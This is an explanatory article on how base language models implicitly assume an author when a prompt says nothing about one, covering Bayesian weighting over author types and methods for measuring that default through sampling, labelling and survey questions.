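# Which author a base language model assumes when the prompt does not say

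## What it means for a model to assume an author

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a huge collection of documents, many of them from the web, adjusting it at each position to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A base model has had only this training. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants started as base models and were made into assistants by further training, called post-training.

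A base model continues documents, and it answers a question only when an answer is the likely continuation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the task roughly as predicting which tokens are most likely to come next if the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. If the prompt is a question about heart medication, the continuation might be a reply, a second question from the same person, or the cookie notice at the bottom of a health website.

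How a text is likely to continue depends on who is writing it, and often the text so far doesn't reveal that. The model still has to output probabilities, and these imply a distribution over possible authors. When the context contains little or nothing about the author, that distribution is the model's default. Saying that a model "assumes" an author means that its probabilities are those a reader with certain expectations about the author would give. The network need not contain anything like a thought about a person.

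### Why good prediction depends on the writer

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give some easy cases in *The Persona Selection Model*. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires modeling Obama, and continuing a forum thread requires some modeling of its participants' goals and writing styles. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas (2022) in *Language Models as Agent Models*.

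Andreas argues that to predict a document well, a model has to account for what its author would believe. He accepts that the training set as a whole has no coherent point of view, since its documents contradict one another. But each document mostly comes from somebody with fairly consistent beliefs, and a good predictor has to predict each one well. His example is a text that begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to assign probability to the other things that such a person would believe.

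Andreas tested the point on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists propositions that its single author believes. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Of the articles he sampled from the network, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. The network had roughly reproduced the even split in its training data, while each article still looked like the work of one author. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for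 A articles, it generated A propositions 89% of the time.

Based on this and on published work on larger models, he claims that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these representations affect what the model generates next. He says the encyclopedia network as a whole isn't an agent with something to communicate, because it can't maintain one set of beliefs from one sample to the next.

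Results from real text are messier. Andreas reviews an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans on questions for which the most common answer on the internet is false. With a generic question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%, although none of the prompts contained information about the test questions. This is consistent with the idea that the prompt changes which author the model predicts. However, the 38% doesn't measure the truthfulness of the model's default author, because a list of questions and answers is already a particular kind of document with its own typical writers.

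### In-context learning as inference

The probability theory behind this came a year earlier, from work on why GPT-3 can learn from examples in a prompt when nobody had trained it to. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the most probability on "Polish". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that this ability follows from ordinary next-token prediction when the training documents have hidden structure.

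Xie and colleagues model the generation of a document in two steps. First, a "concept" θ is drawn from a prior distribution p(θ). Then a hidden Markov model, which moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each one, generates the document using transition probabilities that depend on θ. One concept might be the format of a short Wikipedia biography, which usually goes from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts these documents perfectly has to average over concepts, weighting each by its probability given the text so far. After n examples in the prompt, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one has changed by a factor of exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks toward zero exponentially fast. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens as long as each example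 distinguishes the concepts by more than the error introduced by joining unrelated examples.

The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, so the paper also reports experiments on small networks trained on synthetic documents from a mixture of five concepts. Their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. The ablations, which are perhaps more informative, show that in this setting the networks needed a mixture of concepts to learn from. Extra examples in the prompt didn't help when all the training documents came from one concept, or when the networks were trained on random transitions between tokens, which exposed them to every possible pair of neighbours. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts that were absent from training.

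A concept here is anything that stays fixed through a document and affects its wording. Xie and colleagues don't discuss authors in particular. Treating the author as the hidden variable seems a natural step, and Andreas's encyclopedia makes it concrete. But Xie and colleagues' five synthetic concepts are very different from the people who write on the internet.

### The prediction as a weighted sum

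Write *a* for a type of author. The probability of the next token given the text so far is then

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_a p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, a)\; p(a \mid \text{text}).$$

The first factor in each term is what an author of type *a* would write next. The second is the weight on that type, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$p(a \mid \text{text}) \propto p(\text{text} \mid a)\; p(a).$$

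The likelihood, p(text | a), is the probability that an author of type *a* would have produced the text so far. With no text, the likelihood is the same for every author type, so the weights are just the prior, p(a), which is the purest form of the default.

The sum is an identity of probability theory that holds for any joint distribution over authors and texts, so it doesn't show how a network computes its output. Whoever does the measuring must also choose the types of author, and dividing the same writers by profession, political opinion or skill would give a different prior each time.

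The evidence is mixed on whether trained networks behave as the formula requires. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched the predictions of the exact Bayesian mixture on regression problems where that mixture can be computed. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, which every Bayesian predictor has. This property requires that, when the order of the data carries no information, a predictor's expected future prediction equal its present one. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses the Bayesian answer as a reference for testing networks without presuming that they match it, which seems sensible. Some synthetic experiments with a known prior also look for the mixture weights inside the network.

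The default, then, is a set of weights over possible authors, and describing it as one person ("the model thinks it is a young American man") leaves out most of it. Some of these "authors" are not people. A press release comes from an institution, a terms-of-service page from a template that hundreds of companies have copied, and a server log from a program. Andreas notes that real training data include text from automated processes that nobody could describe as intentional. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The output closed the quotation mark and continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, which a piece of software would probably have written. Claude Opus 4.6 has been through post-training, but they report that its continuations outside chats look much like a base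 model's.

### An example with three authors

Suppose there are only three types of author, with invented prior probabilities of 0.6 for a forum poster, 0.3 for a journalist and 0.1 for a specialist. Suppose also that the text so far is a single sentence.

If the sentence is equally likely under all three authors, each prior weight is multiplied by the same number, so the weights don't change once they are rescaled to sum to 1. If its likelihoods are instead 0.01 for the forum poster, 0.02 for the journalist and 0.08 for the specialist, multiplying them by the prior weights gives 0.006, 0.006 and 0.008. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.020, gives new weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

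| Context | Forum poster | Journalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One sentence, equally likely under all three | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One sentence, likelihoods 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A context is uninformative if its text is equally likely under every author. However long it is, it gives the same weights as an empty context, which contains no evidence. Even a short or bland sentence can be more likely under some authors than others, and so be informative. Xie and colleagues need a similar assumption for the newline that separates their examples, which must not be much more likely under one concept than under another.

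The third context is ambiguous. It leaves all three authors plausible, but it moves the weights far from the prior. Anyone who treated it as neutral would report a default of 0.4 for specialists when the true figure is 0.1. A wide spread of weights doesn't show that a prompt is neutral, because evidence can make the author harder to guess. Here the ambiguous sentence raises the entropy of the weights, a measure of uncertainty, from about 1.30 bits to 1.57 bits.

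Recovering the weights from next-word probabilities requires knowing how each type of author writes. Suppose the word "arrhythmia" has probability 0.001 under the forum poster, 0.01 under the journalist and 0.05 under the specialist. After the uninformative sentence, the model should give it 0.0086 (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05). More than half of that comes from the specialist, who has only a tenth of the weight. If each author's probability for the word stays the same after the ambiguous sentence, the model should give it 0.0233.

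### Why one sample isn't enough

Text that the model generates goes back into its context, where it counts as evidence about the author like any other text. If the prompt in the example above is empty, and the first sentence generated happens to be the one with likelihoods 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08, the specialist's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Two more sentences with the same likelihoods would raise it to 0.78 and then 0.94. A paragraph later, the text reads as if the same person had been writing it from the start.

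But the model drew the first sentence at random. If it starts again with no text, the most probable result is a forum post, which would be just as consistent. If the model follows the formula, the frequencies over many runs will match the prior, with about 60% of the texts being forum posts and about 10% written by specialists. One consistent sample is therefore no evidence that the next sample will have the same author.

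Shanahan and colleagues make the same point with the game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chat model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but they argue that the model only makes each answer fit the earlier ones, without picking an object. The set of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. To test this, one can ask the model to reveal its object and then regenerate that reply. Sometimes the new reply names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues likewise treat the character a model plays as a distribution over characters that the conversation gradually narrows.

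Later experiments support the claim that there is no fixed choice, and show that models are less consistent than the picture of a shrinking set implies. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten items. After every turn, they asked in a side branch of the conversation which item it was. For every off-the-shelf model with a reported figure, the answer changed at least once in 94% or more of the dialogues. When they gave one model extra training to stick to its choice, the lowest figure they reached was 76%.

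Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had settled on a number and answered honestly, its probabilities of "yes" would sum to 1. For 11 of the 17 the sum was below 0.05, because the answer was almost always "no". The answers of those 11 models don't fit any single probability distribution over the numbers. Huang and colleagues read this as a failure to commit to a number, but that alone doesn't explain the low sums, because a model that kept coherent weights over the ten numbers and never chose one would also get a sum of 1. For the same reason, a sum near 1, such as the 0.98 for the smallest Llama model, doesn't show that the model had chosen.

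These were all post-trained models playing games, so the numbers don't carry over to base models continuing documents. But the results are a reason to check whether a real model's implied weights are consistent with each other before relying much on them.

### Two explanations for a stable default

Suppose someone samples a base model many times, from several uninformative contexts, and the texts lean toward the same political opinion every time. Two hypotheses could explain the lean.

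Under the first explanation, the lean is part of p(a), the model's learned prior over who is writing. Writers with that opinion produced more of the training documents, or more of those that begin like the prompt, so the network learned to assign such writers a higher probability.

On the second, it reflects a network-level goal, meaning that the network itself has a preference about outcomes, which shapes its output whichever author it is predicting. Marks and colleagues roughly define agency in this sense as having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred states.

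Both hypotheses resemble views in the literature. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the system that generates the characters has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a similar "operating system" view, in which the network is a neutral simulation engine and any goals belong to the characters inside it. They contrast this with the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the network has its own aims and uses its characters as a mask. They developed the contrast for post-trained assistants and write that people usually see base models as mere predictors. In a footnote, though, they mention a more extreme view, in which a base model is already an agent and text prediction is its mask.

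## Sampling from empty and neutral prompts

The most direct way to estimate a default is to have the model write many texts from as little context as possible, then count how many seem to come from each type of author. The smallest context is usually the start token, a special token that marks the beginning of a document. A model's unconditioned distribution is the distribution of texts it produces from the start token alone. If the model follows the weighted sum given earlier, each author type's share of this distribution equals its prior weight, p(a).

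The procedure has five steps: choose a context, choose the sampling settings, draw many samples, label the author each sample implies, and correct the counts for labelling errors. A careless choice at any step can change the result by more than the differences people usually want to measure.

### Choosing the context

A network needs at least one token before it can predict anything, so a prompt can't be completely empty. The start token comes closest, because it contains no words and marks the place where real documents begin. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral models begin every sequence with a start token, while Qwen and Pythia models don't. For models without one, the natural substitute is the document separator, which developers put between training documents.

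People with access to the training data can also start each text with one ordinary token, drawn at random according to how often it comes first in the training sequences, and let the model write the rest. Mansour and Heckel (2024) did this in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. The method avoids special tokens, but it also hides any mistake the model makes about how documents start.

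Punctuation marks and short neutral phrases can be used as prompts with any model, but even bland text can be evidence about its author. An academic is much more likely than a forum poster to write "This paper discusses", and server logs hardly ever begin with "Actually,". Few documents start with a lone question mark, and those that do may be unusual in other ways.

Using a variety of openings helps less than one might hope. The prior is an average over openings *x*,

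$$p(a) = \sum_x p(x)\; p(a \mid x),$$

but only if each opening has the weight p(x) with which it really occurs. Mansour and Heckel's random first tokens have roughly those weights. A list of phrases that someone has picked by hand and uses equally often does not, so the result is an average over that list and may be far from p(a).

### When an empty prompt is unfamiliar to the model

How closely a bare special token resembles a model's training data depends on how its developers arranged the documents. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes the usual method, called packing. Developers join all the documents into one long string, with special tokens at the boundaries, and cut the string into sequences of a fixed length. Most sequences therefore begin in the middle of a document. Unless the developers mask earlier documents, the model's context at most separators also includes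 the end of an unrelated document. If documents average 1,000 tokens, only about one sequence in 1,000 begins at a boundary, so a separator with nothing before it is rare in training.

Packing also affects what a missing special token means. When a sequence begins with ordinary text, that text is likely to come from somewhere inside a document. Long documents contain more such passages, so a model should give their writers more weight there than at a document's start.

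The same paper includes an experiment on small networks of about 120 million parameters. When every training sequence had begun with a start token, leaving it out at test time raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.69 to 7.56. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, so this increase makes a typical correct token about 130 times less probable. When the training data had no start token, only separators at the ends of documents, putting a separator before the test text made almost no difference.

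Larger models seem less affected by a missing start token. Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama 3.1 8B and found that the loss on short pieces of educational web text rose only from 2.66 to 2.79. For Mistral 7B the loss fell from 2.44 to 2.39, which they attribute to the start token falling outside Mistral's limited attention window during training. A prompt can also have too many start tokens, because some software adds one automatically and the user may type another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second copy raised the loss by only 0.02, and eight copies raised it by 0.27.

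These losses are averages over ordinary text and don't measure how much the mix of authors changes. A more direct check is to sample one set of texts from the bare token and another from a separator that follows several unrelated documents. If the two sets imply different authors, either the bare token is unfamiliar to the model or the earlier documents are influencing the new one.

The start token may be useless for this purpose in some future models. Peng and colleagues propose a training method that skips the prediction at the start token, because they find that this improves the model elsewhere. A model trained this way would get no feedback on which token should come first, so its unconditioned distribution would mean very little.

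### The most probable text is not a typical text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same text on each run, but that text may not show which author the model assumes by default. In 2023, greedy decoding from the separator produced nearly the same Java file on four OpenAI models, two of which OpenAI presented mainly as models for natural language. In 2024, the base version of Llama 3 8B produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question, Mistral's base model began a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and Google's Gemma repeated the start token endlessly.

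These outputs don't show that Llama 3 assumed its author was a quiz writer, or that Mistral assumed a travel blogger, because greedy decoding can produce text that is unlike typical samples from the model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, greedy decoding picks heads on every flip and gives 100 heads in 100 flips. That is the most probable single sequence, but its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

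With text, the most probable sequence tends to be something repetitive or formulaic. Suppose that 1% of all documents are exact copies of one licence notice and the other 99% are all different. The notice is then by far the most probable single text, although 99 samples in 100 will be something else. An arithmetic question has the same advantage if a program made millions like it by filling numbers into a template. (Greedy decoding needn't even find the most probable text as a whole, since a likely first word may lead only to unlikely sentences.)

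So a greedy output can hint that the training set contained a certain kind of data, but it can't show how much. The absence of such a hint is even weaker evidence, since JetMoE produced an ordinary C program even though its developers openly included instruction data late in its training.

Greedy decoding is also prone to loops. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) excluded some models for Czech at this setting because they repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely.

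### Temperature and cut-offs

Temperature and top-p control how random sampling picks tokens. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a T below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p and discards the rest.

Both settings favour common authors over rare ones. In the earlier example, the forum poster, journalist and specialist have prior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose each always begins with a different token.

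| Setting | Forum poster | Journalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7, no cut-off | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Real authors share most of their first words, so a single step distorts the probabilities less than this, but the settings apply at every token and their effects can add up over a text. Only a temperature of 1 with no cut-off leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used a temperature and top-p of 1 for this reason in a study of generated stories.

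Sampling cut-offs exist because generated text gets worse as it gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that a model's uncertainty per token is about right at the beginning of a text, then grows as errors accumulate in the context. It describes lower temperatures, top-p and similar cut-offs as heuristics for suppressing improbable tokens. To measure the default author, it is probably better to sample without them and label only the first few hundred tokens, since the opening often establishes who is writing.

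*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for keeping the passages short. Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with completely public training data. The base models generated text from an empty string and also continued 1,000-token extracts from human documents. The researchers then found the training passage most similar to each piece of output, and compared the similarity with that of human text of the same length. The unprompted text was closer to the training data than the continuations were, especially in short passages. Its similarity generally fell as the passages grew from 50 to 500 tokens.

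Davydov and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the models generalize. One would also expect it if the text drifted away from anything a person would write, and they acknowledge that their measure counts nonsense as novel. Either way, closeness to a training passage doesn't show that the model produces each kind of text in the right proportion.

A sample should end when the model outputs its end-of-document token, because anything after that may have a new author. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, a text can end only if the end token is among them. In its experiments, at most 4.3% of the base models' texts reached the length limit, and cutting a text short matters little to someone who labels only its opening.

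### 256,000 texts from neutral prompts

The largest recent study of this kind is *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* by Kwon and Zou (2026). They wrote 36 openings that name no topic, six in each of six styles. The styles include conversational words ("Well,"), statements ("I want to explore something."), academic phrases ("The findings demonstrate") and bare punctuation. Sixteen models each produced 16,000 texts, 256,000 in total, of up to 4,096 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then assigned a topic to each text.

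The topics ranged from archaeology to cooking and differed a lot among the four model families. Llama's most common topic was literature, at 9.1%, followed by psychology and philosophy. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

| Family | Models | Mathematics and programming | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% |
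| Llama | 5 | lowest of the four | 1.9% |

The paper's model list describes all 16 models as instruct, reasoning or hybrid models, so they had all been through post-training, and it would be a mistake to read these figures as the defaults of base models. Kwon and Zou ran them without the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, because with it the models tended to answer a neutral opening by asking what the user wanted. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary of the same study, claims that this approach gives a glimpse of the model's prior "before alignment and prompting take over".

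The claim about prompting is fair, but the claim about alignment isn't, because removing the template takes away a cue in the context without undoing the changes that post-training made to the network. Some of the output also looks like an assistant's. Among texts that fell into repetition, four polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's. Emails also contain these phrases, so this evidence is only suggestive.

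The topics also varied with the style of the prompt. Academic phrases led to more medicine and biology, while mathematics and programming ranked high after conversational words, step-by-step phrases and punctuation. When Kwon and Zou split the prompts at random into two halves with the same mix of styles, the topic shares barely changed. The shares are therefore stable for this mix, but a different mix would give different shares.

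### Repetitive and broken texts

Without a chat template or a task, some texts collapse into repetition. Kwon and Zou count a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters is repeated at least five times in a row and the repetition takes up at least 5% of the text. By this rule, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Once the repetition started, it nearly always continued to the length limit.

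They cut each of these texts where the repetition began and labelled the part before it. This seems better than discarding the texts, which would make exam writers look rarer than they are if exam questions lead to loops more often than novels do. The repetition itself shouldn't count as evidence about the author, since it may come from how the model generates text rather than from anything people write.

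True base models produce degenerate text at similar rates. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), 2.1% of texts from Gemma 2 2B and 8.1% from Llama 3.1 8B were degenerate, even though the prompts named a topic and the texts stopped after 128 tokens. The study counted nearly empty outputs as degenerate, so its rates aren't directly comparable with Kwon and Zou's.

### Larger samples from true base models

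Mansour and Heckel's study comes closer to measuring a base model's default. They drew 8,192 texts from each of three base models, each trained on a different filtered version of the web. They then took a classifier trained on the original documents to tell the three datasets apart, and used it to guess which dataset each text's model was trained on. It was right 89.15% of the time, compared with 89.76% on the original documents. In a further test, the shares of different sources in the generated text roughly matched the training mixture.

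When they gave single tokens to assistant models instead, they got offers of help, and had to fall back on ordinary instructions.

The labels here identify sources of data rather than authors. But the nearly equal accuracy on human and generated text suggests that a labeller tested on human documents can work about as well on a base model's samples. This may not extend to a writer's age or politics, which leave fainter traces than the formatting of a dataset.

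### Labelling the author

A text's topic doesn't show what kind of author wrote it. A page of algebra could come from a textbook writer, a student asking for help, or a program that generates exercises. To estimate the share of samples from each type of author, researchers have to choose the types in advance and ask the labeller about them. The list should include authors that aren't people and a "can't tell" option.

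Texts labeled "can't tell" should stay in the count, because leaving them out would inflate the share of authors whose writing reveals who they are. Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% of texts labeled "unknown" or "failed", which hardly matters for topics. For authors, the unclear group would probably be much larger, and it wouldn't be random. A doctor is easy to recognize when mentioning patients, but not when writing about a film.

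A language model is a convenient labeller, with a particular weakness for this job. When a text leaves the author open, the labeller may fall back on the sort of writer that it considers most likely. The result is then partly a measurement of the labeller's default. (Asking the base model itself who is writing raises related problems, which the next section takes up.)

Agreement between labellers doesn't rule this out, because they can share the same bias. Kwon and Zou had two other models relabel 32,768 of their texts. Any two labellers chose the same topic 72% to 75% of the time, and all three agreed on 63% of the texts. The broad pattern across model families stayed the same, but the check against human judgment was only a rough inspection of about 200 labels.

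### How many samples

Suppose for now that the labels are perfect. If a type of author has a true share *p* and there are *n* independent samples, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a 10% share estimated from 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 8.1% to 11.9%. The difference between two models measured this way has a standard error of 1.34 points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error for one model to 0.5 points takes 3,600 samples.

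The formula treats every text as an independent draw from a single distribution. That holds for the start token, but a set of hand-picked prompts adds another error because the share can vary between prompts. For Kwon and Zou's 16,000 texts per model, the formula gives a standard error of 0.24 points for a 10% share. But those texts came from only 36 openings, about 444 texts each. If the share varied between openings with a standard deviation of 12 points, the average over 36 openings would have a standard error of 2 points (12 divided by the square root of 36) as an estimate for neutral openings in general. Generating more texts from the same openings wouldn't reduce that error. Anyone using neutral prompts should therefore calculate the share for each prompt and report how much the shares vary.

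### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

A labeller makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it recognizes an author of the type in question, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it correctly rejects anyone else. If the true share is θ, the expected observed share is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

If a labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the true share of specialist texts is 10%, then in 1,000 texts it correctly labels 90 of the 100 specialist texts and wrongly labels 45 of the other 900 as specialist. The observed share is 13.5%, and a third of the texts labelled specialist are mislabelled.

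Solving the equation for θ gives the correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.135 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.085}{0.85} = 0.10.$$

With these error rates, the raw figure is too high for any true share below one third and too low for any above it. Uncorrected labels therefore make a default look more evenly spread than it is. The error is proportionally largest for rare authors. A true share of 1% would appear as 5.85%, and about 85% of the texts with that label would be mislabelled. For more than two types of author, the same correction uses a matrix of the probabilities that the labeller gives each label to each true type. Applying the inverse of that matrix to the raw shares recovers the true shares.

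The correction has a cost in precision. Even if both error rates are known exactly, dividing by 0.85 raises the standard error in the example to 1.27 points. In practice somebody has to estimate them from a calibration set of texts with trusted labels, and this adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p_{\text{obs}}(1-p_{\text{obs}})}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

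where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of calibration texts that do and don't come from the author type in question. With 100 of each, the standard error in the example grows to 2.7 points, nearly three times the figure for perfect labels. Generating 10,000 texts instead of 1,000 would only bring it down to 2.4.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nine texts in ten are by other authors and a small error in the specificity changes the count a great deal. Using 180 of the 200 calibration texts for other authors and 20 for specialists would lower the standard error to 2.3 points without adding any texts. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot set to find a good split.

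The best source of trusted labels is less obvious, because a generated text has no real author. One option is to use human documents whose writers are known, which gives true labels but on a slightly different kind of text. The other is to have people label a selection of the model's own samples, which is the right kind of text, but those labels only record what readers guess about the author. It seems worth using both and checking that the error rates are similar.

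The calibration set doesn't need the same mix of authors as the samples, as long as the labeller's error rates are the same in both. Those rates may differ between base models, for instance if specialists are easier to recognize in one model's text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing a calibration set between models without a justification, and shows that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

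## Asking the model who is writing

Asking the model who is writing takes less work than sampling thousands of texts and labelling their authors. One can have the model complete a sentence about the writer, such as "My job is to", give it survey questions, or show it a text and ask who wrote it. However, the wording of a question is itself evidence about the author, so it can change which author the model assumes. The model also usually has to answer by picking a letter or word from a short list, which introduces biases unrelated to authors.

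### Openings that describe the writer

People write "My job is to" in job applications, interviews and staff profiles, and hardly ever when they review a phone or ask for a recipe. So if a base model continues that phrase with sentences about patients, pupils and sales targets, this doesn't show that it assumes its authors are nurses, teachers and managers when the phrase is absent. "My purpose is" probably selects an even less typical group of writers, including thesis writers, charities and novelists writing about robots.

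The earlier example of the forum poster, journalist and specialist, with prior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose that out of every 100,000 texts of each type, 1 by forum posters, 2 by journalists and 12 by specialists begin with "My job is to". After this opening, Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A perfect model would write as a specialist in half of its continuations, although specialists write a tenth of all texts.

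The 0.5 correctly measures p(a | opening), the distribution of authors among texts that begin this way. Dividing each share by the rate at which that author uses the opening would recover the default ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. These rates have to come from documents with known authors, and they would be very uncertain for such a rare phrase.

Adding more self-description openings doesn't help, because "My job is to", "I work as" and "My role involves" all favour people who describe their work. If the answers agree across a dozen such openings, this shared bias may be the reason. These openings are better suited to comparing a model with itself, for instance with and without steering (adding a vector to its activations), because the bias applies equally in both cases.

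The "I" in the continuation may also not be the author. If the model continues "My purpose is" with "to serve the crew of this ship", the speaker is a machine and the implied writer is a novelist.

### Opinion surveys

Another method is to give the model survey questions about the world instead of asking it to describe itself. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. They classed four of the models as base models, based on the companies' public descriptions. The prompt contained only the question and its lettered options. The researchers read the probability of each letter as the next token, excluded the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They called the result the model's default opinion distribution.

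They then compared this distribution with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least total movement of probability, counted in steps between neighbouring options, that turns one distribution into the other. With N options the distance can't exceed N − 1, so they defined alignment as the average over questions of

$$1 - \frac{\text{distance}}{N-1},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match.

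| Political group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | j1-jumbo (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.796 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.792 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.785 | 0.711 |

The base models came closest to moderates, by a margin of less than 0.02, and the post-trained model came closest to liberals. Santurkar and colleagues also found the base models closest to people with lower incomes and to Protestants and Catholics. They reported that every model was a poor match for widowed people and people aged 65 or over. One could read these results as describing the default author as a moderate, lower-income, Christian American.

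### Answers that follow the letter

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. A base model's answers to both questions had nearly the same entropy. The entropy depended mainly on the model's size and hardly on the question.

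To find out why, they kept the letters in alphabetical order and shuffled the answers among them. A model that responds only to content should then pick each letter equally often. They measured "A-bias" as the probability of "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. All the models had substantial A-bias, and it was worst in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. GPT-2 would seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on which sex was listed first.

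Averaging the answers over all the orders made the base models' distributions almost uniform, whatever the question or model size. This can't be a sensible expectation about authors, since far fewer than half of the people who write online gave birth in the past year. A model that ignores what the answers say would produce the same result. If it gives "A" a probability of 70% whatever "A" stands for, each of two answers gets exactly 50% after averaging.

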